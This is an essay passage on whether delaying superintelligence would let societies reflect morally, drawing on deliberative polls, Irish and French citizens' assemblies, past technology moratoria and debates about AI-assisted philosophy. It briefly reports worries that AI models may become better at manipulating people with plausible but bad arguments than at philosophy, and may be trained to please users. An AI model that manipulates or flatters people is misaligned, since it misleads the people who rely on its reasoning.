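The parties in Dallas moved closer together, but a society could also become less divided for poor reasons, for example because everyone drifts towards the average. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to tell drifting from reconsidering. They took every possible pair of participants and checked whether the one who had supported a proposal more strongly before the discussion still did so afterwards. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

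τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If everyone shifts by the same amount, or moves the same proportion of the way to the average, their order doesn't change and τ stays at 1. A lower τ means more reordering, which the researchers call opinion mixing.

The data came from two large online deliberative polls run with the technology company Meta. One, in 2022, covered rules for virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The other, in 2023, covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries. Participants' opinions mixed more than the control groups' on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

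The effect was consistent but small. In 2022 the typical τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. This means that about 62% of pairs kept their order after a discussion and 65% kept it without one, so discussion reordered only two or three extra pairs in every hundred. Even without discussion, more than a third of pairs changed places, probably because many people had no firm opinion about virtual worlds and gave a slightly different answer each time. Kiley and Vaisey had to separate the same sort of noise from real changes of mind.

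Discussion also didn't reliably produce agreement. In the control groups, disagreement (measured by the variance of the answers) fell on nearly every question, just because people answered twice. Among those who took part in the discussions in 2022, disagreement rose on 28 of the 71 questions. On the typical question it fell by 4.0%, less than the 6.8% in the control group. In 2023 it fell by 9.3% among participants, more than the 5.8% in the control group. Discussion seems to strengthen both the random steps and the shared pull from the earlier illustration, and the balance between them depends on the question.

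### Group polarisation

The best-known objection to deliberation is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. If most members of a group lean the same way, most of the arguments they hear will favour that side. Members also compare themselves with each other and don't want to seem lukewarm. Sunstein called this the law of group polarisation. It could make a long delay harmful, because ten years of argument among like-minded people might leave a society more divided than it was at the start.

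Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes both causes, because random assignment and balanced briefings keep the arguments from being one-sided, and private questionnaires mean that nobody has to impress the group. The Dallas results support them, as do those from a 2004 online deliberative poll reported in Westwood's *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (2015). In the online poll, the average participant kept the same answer on 4.4 of nine questions, moved to a more extreme one on 2.4 and moved towards the middle on 2.2. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty studies of deliberation in general, which were about evenly split on whether it increases polarisation.

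Sunstein's objection therefore fails against well-designed events but may still apply to ordinary life. Fishkin and colleagues accept that most political talk takes place among people who agree and draws on sources they like. Extra years of such talk could easily widen divisions, so the Dallas results support delay only if someone funds similar events, including moderators, briefings and accommodation.

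### Persuasive talkers and an artificial setting

Westwood studied why people changed their minds, using 264 participants in 15 groups who had discussed trade and the war in Iraq by voice chat. Assistants graded more than 2,300 statements by how well the speaker justified them, and recorded whether the speaker was addressing the whole group or one person. Participants moved towards the views of people who addressed well-justified arguments to them personally. Learning more facts about an issue made no detectable difference to their opinions.

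Goyal and colleagues found something similar in transcripts from 116 student groups. When the speakers in a group mostly supported a proposal, the group's opinion moved in favour of it, even among people who had said nothing on the subject. The shift was larger when speakers justified what they said, but not when they raised new ideas.

Both studies could be taken to show that the outcome depends on who happens to be a good talker, or that people respond to good arguments, as they should. The second interpretation goes a little too far, because Goyal and colleagues counted a statement as justified if it contained examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can mislead. Both findings are also correlational, so people who were about to change their minds anyway may have attracted more arguments or spoken more favourably.

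When an event has forty separate groups, the influence of eloquent people on opposite sides will roughly cancel out, unless one side is better at arguing. A single assembly of a hundred people has much less protection against being swayed by a few members, and the only way to find out how far they shaped its conclusions would be to repeat it with another hundred people.

Another objection is that no real public deliberates like this. Participants receive briefings, free travel and a polite moderator, then go home to partisan news. Fishkin replies that the conditions are artificial on purpose, because the aim is to learn what people would think under good conditions. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose challenge *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses, is concerned with the people who didn't take part. If the participants changed their minds, they no longer think like the rest of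 the public, who may see no reason to defer to them. Telling the others that they would have agreed had they taken part is unlikely to satisfy them.

### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

Ireland has dealt with Lafont's problem by letting a small citizens' assembly deliberate and then asking all voters to decide. Members of a citizens' assembly are randomly selected and meet over weeks or months. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, they vote on what to recommend to a government or parliament.

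The Irish Convention on the Constitution, which first met in December 2012, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. It spent one weekend in April 2013 on same-sex marriage, and 79% of the members who voted were in favour. The government called a referendum for May 2015, and 62% of voters agreed. A new Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then took up abortion, which the constitution had banned in almost all cases since 1983. After five weekends, 87% voted against keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be available for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban.

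From December 2022 to April 2023, 184 French citizens met for nine weekends in a convention on the end of life, and about three-quarters of those who voted wanted some form of assisted dying. President Emmanuel Macron's government introduced a bill in 2024, but it lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly that June. Members of parliament started again the next year. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the final version on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241, after the Senate had rejected it three times. The bill allows adults with a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage to ask a doctor for help to die, and requires them to wait at least two days before confirming the request.

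The prime minister asked the Constitutional Council to check the law on three points, most importantly human dignity, according to LCP's *Aide à mourir*. The Council upheld the law with reservations on 14 August. RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) quotes Macron's view that the ruling completed an exemplary democratic debate.

| Subject | First meeting | Recommendation | Referendum | Law passed | Time from first meeting to law |
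|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage (Ireland) | December 2012 | April 2013 | May 2015, 62% yes | October 2015 | 2 years 10 months |
| Abortion (Ireland) | October 2016 | April 2017 | May 2018, 66% yes | December 2018 | 2 years 2 months |
| Family and care (Ireland) | January 2020 | April 2021 | March 2024, 68% and 74% no | None | – |
| Assisted dying (France) | December 2022 | April 2023 | None | July 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

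In the three cases that led to a law, citizens finished their part within about six months, and politicians took 20 to 39 months to act. A one-year delay would therefore be long enough for an assembly to make a recommendation, but none of these countries turned one into law that quickly.

The third row shows that an assembly's conclusions may not predict how the public will vote. The Irish constitution still says that the state recognises the support a woman gives it by "her life within the home". An assembly on gender equality recommended replacing this with a duty on the state to support care, and widening the definition of the family beyond marriage. Nearly every party in parliament backed the two amendments the government put to voters on 8 March 2024, but voters rejected both by large margins.

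Defenders of assemblies point out that the government had watered down the proposal on care, so that the state would only "strive" to support it. This explains some of the No votes, since campaigners for disabled people objected to the wording. Other voters found the definition of a family vague or disliked removing the mention of mothers. Voters had not heard the assembly's months of evidence, and nobody knows how they would have voted if they had.

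### Whether the assemblies changed anyone's mind

In Ireland, most of the change in opinion came before the assemblies. Polls generally showed a majority for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it. In the 1983 abortion referendum, 33% of voters opposed putting a ban into the constitution, and in the 2018 referendum, 66% voted to take it out. That is a change of 33 points in about 35 years, or between nine and ten points per decade. If opinion moved at a steady pace, it moved about a point and a half in the 19 months between the assembly's first meeting and the vote. In an exit poll in 2018, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote.

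A better case for the Irish assemblies is that they made it politically safer for politicians to act. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that abortion was lawful when a woman's life was at risk, but parliament took 21 years to pass a law putting the ruling into practice. Governments of both main parties preferred to avoid the subject. When the government set up the assembly in 2016, critics accused it of delaying again, but the assembly's result made the subject harder to avoid. The result also made a more liberal law seem possible. Polls at the time suggested that many voters wanted abortion only in limited circumstances, such as after rape, and few politicians had expected the assembly to go further. Parliament later allowed abortion on request in the first twelve weeks. Micheál Martin, then leader of the opposition, announced during the process that he had changed his mind, and credited the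 evidence the parliamentary committee had heard.

Voters don't accept every proposal that an assembly recommends. On the day that Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, 73% of them rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the same convention had proposed. The convention had been almost evenly divided on the idea. Its approval doesn't seem to have done much to help a proposal that the public didn't already like.

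Large majorities in France had told pollsters for two decades that they wanted some form of assisted dying, so the citizens' convention can hardly have created that view. It may have encouraged Macron to act, but it didn't win over the Senate, and the Assembly vote was fairly close.

None of these cases has a control group. Ireland might have legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 or 2018 without a convention, and nobody surveyed the same voters before and after an assembly to see whether it had persuaded them. Most plausibly, assemblies shortened the time between a change in public opinion and a change in law, perhaps by several years in the case of abortion. That would be useful during a delay, but only for questions the public had already mostly thought through.

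### What ten years of deliberation would take

Ireland has probably used assemblies on national questions more seriously than any other country. It convened six between 2012 and 2024, on subjects from marriage to drug use, and two of them led to major moral reforms. A country that copied Ireland could expect perhaps five assemblies and one or two such reforms during a ten-year delay. It could hold more assemblies at once, but each recommendation needs time in parliament, which was already the slow part of the process.

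Five assemblies would involve about 500 people, but changing the views of a whole population would require far more to take part. If a country with 50 million adults wanted each of them to spend one weekend in a deliberative poll during the ten years, it would have to host five million people a year, or about 96,000 every weekend, in some 7,400 groups of 13. Assuming travel, hotels and pay cost €1,000 per person, the total would be €5 billion a year. A rich country could afford this, but it would struggle to find 7,400 neutral moderators.

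How much the money would change opinion depends almost entirely on how long the effects last. Suppose a weekend moves opinion on some question by 15 points, as with voting rights for people leaving prison. If the change fades steadily to nothing over a year, then at any moment only a tenth of the population still shows any effect, averaging 7.5 points. National opinion would differ by less than one point from what it would have been without the weekends. If half of the change were permanent, national opinion would have moved by at least 7.5 points by the end of the decade, probably more than generational replacement would move it in the same time. The three-month results from the Democratic Reform event leave room for hope that some changes last, but the ten-month results from Dallas are closer to the case where the change fades completely.

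Everyone could instead deliberate at once, shortly before the decision. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed this in 2004 as Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would meet in small groups before a presidential election. The effects would then have little time to fade, and most of the ten-year delay would hardly matter. But in the imaginary country, 50 million people would need almost four million groups on the same day, more than any country could staff with trained moderators. Fishkin and colleagues hope that software can moderate the groups instead.

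### Questions that assemblies have not faced

The public had argued about marriage, abortion and assisted dying for decades before an assembly considered them, and the people most affected could speak for themselves or had relatives who could. No national assembly seems to have considered whether to end animal farming, how many people there should be in the distant future, what rights a digital mind would have or who may settle other galaxies. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity came closest in 2022, when it recommended amending the constitution to give rights to nature. Assemblies have also worked almost entirely within single countries, while a decision about superintelligence or space would bind everybody.

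A random sample of citizens can't include animals or people who don't exist yet. America in One Room is slightly encouraging, because opinion moved sharply in favour of undocumented immigrants even though none took part, as only registered voters were eligible. However, many participants had undocumented friends or relatives and could describe their lives, which nobody could do for a digital mind.

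Citizens have already deliberated about AI policy. Meta held a poll on it in 2023, and 400 first-time voters discussed AI in Washington in July 2026, according to the Hoover Institution, one of the hosts. Meta's earlier poll on virtual worlds is the best indication of how people deal with a subject they have hardly thought about. Discussion helped participants form opinions. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3%, compared with a fall from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. But disagreement also often grew after these discussions. People who deliberate about the ownership of galaxies may likewise form opinions and find that they disagree.

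## What societies did with past moratoria

A deliberative poll lasts a weekend, and a citizens' assembly usually finishes within months. Scientists or governments have occasionally held a technology back for longer, partly to give people time to think about it. The four cases in the table are the closest precedents for a delay, although each concerned a single technique while the rest of science and the economy carried on.

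| Technology | Length | Who deliberated | Ethics on the agenda? | Result | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7-month halt from July 1974; US rules in July 1976 | About 150 scientists and a few lawyers | No | Laboratory safety rules | Agencies relaxed the rules; moral disputes returned |
| Embryo research in Britain | 8 years from committee to law (1982–1990) | A committee of 16, then Parliament | Yes | A 14-day limit | Pressure to extend the limit |
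| Heritable genome editing | Repeated calls for a halt since 2015 | Mostly scientists and ethicists | Yes, in principle | No binding global rule | Edited babies in 2018; a call in 2025 for ten more years |
| New modified crops in the EU | 5 years 7 months (October 1998 to May 2004) | Ministers and officials; in Britain, also the public | In part | Labelling and tracing rules | Countries still disagree about growing them |

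### Asilomar and the questions it left out

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He described the plan at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such experiments. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that they mostly discussed ethics, though Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards.

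Three years later he got that discussion. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until a conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied. The conference met for four days in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and most participants agreed that research could resume under strict rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that assigned each type of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing.

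Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that they had deliberately left ethics off the agenda because there was little time and they thought it premature to discuss applications that were still speculative. This worked very well for setting safety rules. Over the next twenty years, researchers did millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and regulators loosened the rules until most experiments needed no regulation.

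The moral dispute continued elsewhere. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that it began before Asilomar. In the late 1950s the geneticist Hermann Muller looked forward to cloning people of outstanding ability, and in the 1960s West German critics compared such ideas with Nazi eugenics. Asilomar narrowed the discussion to laboratory risks, but by the mid-1980s West Germans were arguing about cloning, embryo research and genetic engineering more fiercely than people in France, Britain or the United States.

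*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, interprets the later fight over modified crops as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded. That may be partly right, but people also opposed the crops because they distrusted large companies and worried about their food, and a few extra days on ethics in 1975 would hardly have prevented that. Berg doubted that the method would work on more contentious subjects. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes his 2008 view that such a conference would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

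Ordinary citizens set the moral questions aside too. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the board recommended stricter safeguards than the national ones but considered the "philosophical issues" outside its remit.

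### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's rule on embryo research is a better test, because the people who wrote it had to address the moral question. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow. Research continued in the meantime, so this was a period of deliberation more than a moratorium. The committee's 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian, and they disagreed most about experiments on embryos.

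*The beginning of becoming a human* describes how the committee avoided the disagreement by declining to say when a person's life begins, because any answer would mix facts with moral judgments. The committee instead asked how late in an embryo's development researchers could justifiably use and destroy it. It chose 14 days, roughly when the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout. Three members dissented because they wanted no research on embryos at all.

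Parliament took another six years to act on the report. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, though the bill later ran out of time. Before the government's own bill reached Parliament, The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* reported that about four in five MPs seemed to think an embryo should have all the rights of a human being. But in April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the limit.

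The number voting against research fell by only 45 in five years. Most of the large swing in the result came from supporters who had not voted in 1985 or had entered Parliament since. Scientists and patients had used the time to campaign. The delay mattered a great deal to the result, but there is little sign that it converted many opponents.

The 14-day limit also lasted because for a long time scientists could not have exceeded it anyway. Nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for two weeks until 2016, when one team in Britain and one in the United States reached the limit and ended their experiments, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* recounts. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition on going further. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, which explains the society's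 thinking, describes the 14-day rule as a compromise with deeply held beliefs about the embryo.

British law has not changed. The fertility regulator proposed updating the Act in 2023, and according to PoliticsHome the government has given no formal response. In June 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics urged ministers to act. Warnock had opposed reopening the question. In a newspaper report copied by News Sniffer, she warned that opponents would use any attempt to extend the limit as a chance to attack all embryo research. She evidently thought the old disagreement remained more than thirty years after her committee had worked around it.

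### Calls to halt heritable genome editing

By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it cheap and fairly easy to change DNA. That March, Berg and other prominent biologists called for a worldwide halt to changes that children would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) recounts that China then tightened its law and that He served three years in prison.

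In 2019, specialists from seven countries called for another moratorium, asking governments to agree not to allow births of children with heritable genetic edits until certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that the field was divided. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year halt. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited a lack of evidence on safety, few cases where patients would need the technique, and no global ethical consensus. The Progress Educational Trust's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force.

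More time has passed since the first call for a moratorium than the ten years the new one would last. Yet in August 2026, Smith and Hunt wrote in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that inclusive public dialogue had still not adequately addressed issues such as eugenics and inequality. The next ten years seem unlikely to go better unless somebody takes responsibility for organising that dialogue and deciding when it has gone far enough.

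The dangers of editing embryos have also hidden the moral disagreement about it. ISCT lists a June 2026 news report on an experiment in which a newer editing method repaired some mutations in embryos and created others. While the technique remains unsafe, a parent who longs for it and a bishop who thinks it wrong in principle can both support waiting. If researchers make it safe, the two will no longer agree, and the years of apparent consensus will not have prepared them for the argument.

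### Europe's halt on modified crops

After authorising two kinds of carnation in October 1998, the European Union approved no more genetically modified plants for over five years, though it never formally decided to stop. France and Greece led a call for a halt at a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, according to a chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and its panel later found that a general halt had existed in practice. FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU loses GM foods ruling* reports that approvals had already resumed in May 2004. New laws required companies to label modified food and trace where it came from.

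Britain spent part of this time on a national debate called "GM Nation?". *The politics of GM in the UK* reports that more than 37,000 people took part in 2003 and 86% opposed growing the crops. The organisers concluded that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003).

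Anyone could attend the debate, so people who already felt strongly were the most likely to come, and their answers don't show that reflection produced firm opposition among people in general. Independent evaluators commissioned a survey of the public just after the debate and found only 36% opposed to modified food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The two questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the 50-point gap. A deliberative poll largely avoids this selection problem because it begins with a random sample.

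GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that the evaluators found most of the debate's aims unclear and thought that ministers' statements at the time could have damaged the debate's credibility. Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind. In March 2004 the government approved one genetically modified maize with conditions, and the manufacturer withdrew it within weeks.

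Labelling let shoppers avoid genetically modified food, but it didn't settle whether farmers should grow the crops. In 2015 the EU largely gave up on a common policy on cultivation and let each country ban it on its own territory, and more than half of them did.

### Why some pauses produced a rule

In the two cases that produced a workable rule, somebody had narrowed a broad dispute to a question that a committee could answer. At Asilomar the question was how to contain a bacterium. Warnock's committee had a harder task, since no experiment could settle how an embryo should be treated, but it found a limit that an inspector could check by counting days. Both cases also had a body that could enforce the rule. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants, and Parliament could make it a crime to keep an embryo past the limit.

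The halt proposed for genome editing would end after ten years, but the organisations that called for it have no power to enforce it or to settle the ethical dispute by then. In the EU, ministers blocked approvals without asking anyone to work out what would end the dispute. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Asilomar and Warnock also had an easier job in one respect, because their rules let most researchers do most of what they wanted, whereas any rule on modified crops would disappoint either the growers or their opponents.

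The safety rule took two years from the first letter, and the moral compromise took eight years from the first committee. Both would fit within a ten-year delay. But Parliament needed only a majority in one country, whereas rival governments would have to agree on a rule for superintelligence.

Neither rule depended on agreement about values. People who believed that a week-old embryo is a person lost a vote and went on living under the 14-day limit. They did not come to accept it for reasons of their own, as Rawls's overlapping consensus would require. Losing was easier to bear because a later Parliament could change the law, and both sides have kept trying to change it. A decision that locked in much of the future would give the losers no second chance, so they would have much more reason to resist it. Compromises like Britain's therefore seem best suited to decisions that people can revisit,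 including the terms of the delay itself.

### Whether a pause would slow moral change

A pause might achieve too little, and several critics of the long reflection that MacAskill and Ord propose think it could make moral thinking worse.

Larks, who writes about effective altruism under that name, argues that people reason best when they suffer for misunderstanding the world, as societies do in war and firms do in commerce. If a long reflection removed these pressures, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or made people look good. Without economic growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight over resources. Larks's historical example is Japan, which largely closed itself to the world for more than two centuries and, as far as Larks knows, made no great intellectual advance as a result. Lukas Gloor adds that people often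 commit to a moral cause out of desperation about the state of the world, and that a safe and comfortable period would remove that desperation.

Growth continued in all four cases, so they can't test what happens when it stops. They do offer some support for the idea that practical pressure makes people focus on an issue. By 1980 the committee overseeing recombinant DNA in Cambridge was close to dormant, and the city had accidentally repealed its own rules. Then a biotechnology company, Biogen, wanted to open a laboratory there, and in April 1981 the council passed a new ordinance that covered commercial work. However, according to Scheffler's account, Alfred Vellucci, the politician who had led the opposition, came to welcome the companies because they would bring jobs and tax revenue, which is a respectable reason but has little to do with the ethics of genetic engineering.

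Competition between European powers rewarded the slave trade for centuries, so competition is not a reliable guide to moral truth. But Figueroa and Fouka's evidence suggests that British industrial growth gave power to people who opposed slavery, so a society that had frozen its economy in 1780 might have kept slaves for longer. This is a good reason not to stop growth in general, but a much weaker reason not to postpone one technology. Larks admits that it isn't clear whether MacAskill's version of the long reflection would prohibit growth, and Ord's version lets most kinds of progress continue.

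Robin Hanson objects that preventing all changes that are too difficult to reverse for centuries would take coordination so strong and intrusive that it would deserve the name "world government". Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up to such changes within a few decades. He adds that people would grow used to a static world and come to see it as right. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

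The 1974 halt required only a letter, because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of their scientists cared what their colleagues thought. He Jiankui showed how fragile that arrangement becomes once a technique is cheap. Hanson can accept both examples, since he grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Defenders of long reflection reply that it need only rule out changes that are irreversible in principle. Hanson answers that people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they spent enough, so the rule would have to depend on how much reversal costs, and it would then prohibit a great many ordinary changes. This argument seems strong against a reflection that lasts centuries and tries to keep every option open, but weak against a ten-year halt to a single kind of AI.

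The evidence for his fear that a moratorium will become permanent is mixed. The American rules on recombinant DNA included a procedure for amending them, and officials used it within a few years. The 14-day limit has lasted 36 years, partly because even supporters of research can be afraid to change it, as Warnock's warning shows. The gene-therapy organisations proposed an end date, but they could still ask for another ten years in 2035.

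Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that there is a single best future for a long reflection to discover, and suggests that moral thinking may work only within real situations. Much of the record fits the second point. Britain appointed Warnock's committee four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, and China changed its law after the gene-edited twins were born. Scientists lost their fear of recombinant DNA by working with it, which a longer moratorium would have prevented.

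But the students in Sicily and the German critics of the 1960s argued about human genetic engineering decades before anyone could do it, and eugenics, which worried them, is still on Smith and Hunt's list. People seem able to recognise a moral problem long before they face it, but they have seldom settled on a rule in advance. During a delay, they would face plenty of real situations involving existing AI systems, but none involving superintelligence. If Stocker is right, they would then make decisions about superintelligence with rules they had worked out for something else.

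## Whether AI could speed moral reflection up

During a delay, people could also use existing AI systems to help them reflect. The historical record and surveys show how fast moral views changed when people found almost all their arguments and ran almost all their discussions themselves. If AI could help with both, people might get as far in ten years as they used to in several decades. Plan A would give them time to do this by holding AI at about the level of the best human experts for some years.

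### Whether to pause now or later

If AI can speed up reflection, a pause should be worth more once AI is good enough to do so. Wei Dai and Tom Davidson argued about this in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, which opened on the EA Forum in April 2026. MacAskill expects humanity to achieve only a small part of what it could, even if it survives, and Dai asked why MacAskill still wants to wait for human-level AI before pausing. Dai would pause immediately, so that researchers could study how anyone solves philosophical problems and try to make AI better at solving them.

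Davidson, who works at Forethought, replied that a pause would help such projects much more, "plausibly by 10x", once AI could do a good part of the work. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He called his view very tentative, and the factor of ten is a guess. If it is right, a one-year pause at the later date would help these projects as much as a ten-year pause today.

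Dai doubts that AI will be much help by the time of the later pause. Developers train models on huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. By then, models might be far better at mathematics, coding and manipulating people than at philosophy. They could even slow philosophy down by producing bad but plausible arguments that convince people. Dai therefore wants an early pause to fix this weakness first.

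Davidson answered that models have been pretty good at philosophy so far. He also expects AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. Dai has made the same point about speed elsewhere, so their disagreement is about whether AI would do philosophy well.

They also disagree about how many pauses politics would allow. Davidson had thought of political will as limited and best saved for when a pause would achieve the most. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, arguing that an early one would set a precedent and create mechanisms for another. If it lasted until developers could build philosophically competent AI, Dai argued, later pauses would be much easier. Davidson accepted that an early pause might make a later one more likely, but said it could also discredit the idea if it achieved nothing useful. He thinks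 a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing. He suspects that a slowdown of the same total length would work better than a complete stop, because researchers could deal with problems as they arose.

Past moratoria provide only a hint about who is right. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA work after the scientists' own halt had ended, so the first halt had evidently not used up the will for a second. But a city council stopping a few laboratories is very different from rival powers agreeing to a treaty.

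How much a later pause would gain depends on what AI speeds up. AI might help people find arguments, settle factual disputes, draft compromises, or change what they care about. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Finding and judging arguments

Academic philosophers have begun to use AI in their research, and their colleagues are arguing about it. Kaufman (2026), a philosopher who dislikes the practice, writes on the blog Leiter Reports that some defenders compare it to a spell-checker and others promise "intellectual immortality".

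The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives a personal impression that current models are better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a more systematic test of how well models judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones, although the researchers saw reasons why more advanced models might do worse, for example if developers had trained them harder to please users. This counts against the fear that models' philosophical ability will stagnate while their other abilities improve. It doesn't address Dai's worry that philosophy will improve more slowly than persuasion or coding.

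Tests of this kind are still rare. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced one for the philosophy of law, which they called a first step. It has separate tasks for understanding a theory and for applying it in legal reasoning.

Judging arguments is also only part of research. The research group Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

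These results apply only loosely to ethics. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context and use tools, which moral philosophers need to do less. Epoch's staff also know what good work looks like, whereas philosophers often disagree about that. Even a model that could only collect existing arguments might help a great deal with a cause whose arguments are strong but little known, though it would help much less with a new question such as who should own galaxies.

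Producing more arguments may not help settle a moral question. Dai describes a philosophical debate as a tree in which every argument has replies, which have replies of their own. If each argument had three replies, the tenth round would contain about 59,000. AI could write them all, but people couldn't read them in time to make a decision and would be tempted to let AI draw the conclusion as well.

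Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is for philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, for developers to use the grades to make better systems, and for those systems to grade the next generation. This works only if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. The philosophers' initial grading looks unreliable, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even specialists' moral verdicts depend on how cases are worded and ordered.

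Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust it on the others. This avoids relying on philosophers as judges. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may also depend on starting with the right intuitions, and success in physics or forecasting wouldn't show whether an AI has them. The plan also requires superintelligence, so a society that is delaying superintelligence to reflect first couldn't use it.

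Dai made an early version of the warning in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, which compares AI's attempts at philosophy to the six-fingered hands that image generators used to draw. Image generators have become much better at hands, but there is no check on a moral argument as simple as counting fingers.

### Wording compromises

There is better evidence that AI can help people reach compromises. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues published a study of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains how it works. Members of a group write down their opinions, one language model drafts statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how far people would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the result, and the system revises it. In a large British study, a little over 56% of participants preferred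 its statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead given that 50% would have meant no difference. The statements also took account of dissenting views instead of simply following the majority.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), groups that used the system in a citizens' assembly also moved towards a common position and became less polarised. This change would matter more for a delay if it lasted, but most of the change among the Dallas participants disappeared within ten months.

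Some critics think deliberation should not aim at agreement. Volpe, whose objection *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises, points out that Habermas himself did not want it to aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) makes the good reply that common ground can include a shared account of what the group disagrees about, and people could then vote or bargain over the remaining points. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* addresses a different danger, that a system looking for broad support will ignore small groups. It argues for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every possible deliberation, so that they can at least block the statements they most dislike.

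AI makes mediation faster and could ease the shortage of neutral moderators, one obstacle to large-scale deliberation. But *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. That would save a great deal of time, but people would not hear the arguments behind the agreements their representatives reached. On MacAskill's view that people should draw their own moral conclusions, this would skip the part that matters, which is people's own reasoning.

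Politics would also limit the gain. In the Irish and French cases that led to a law, politicians took up most of the time. Even if AI had let the citizens finish in a day, the laws would have arrived only 9% to 23% sooner.

### Persuasion and facts

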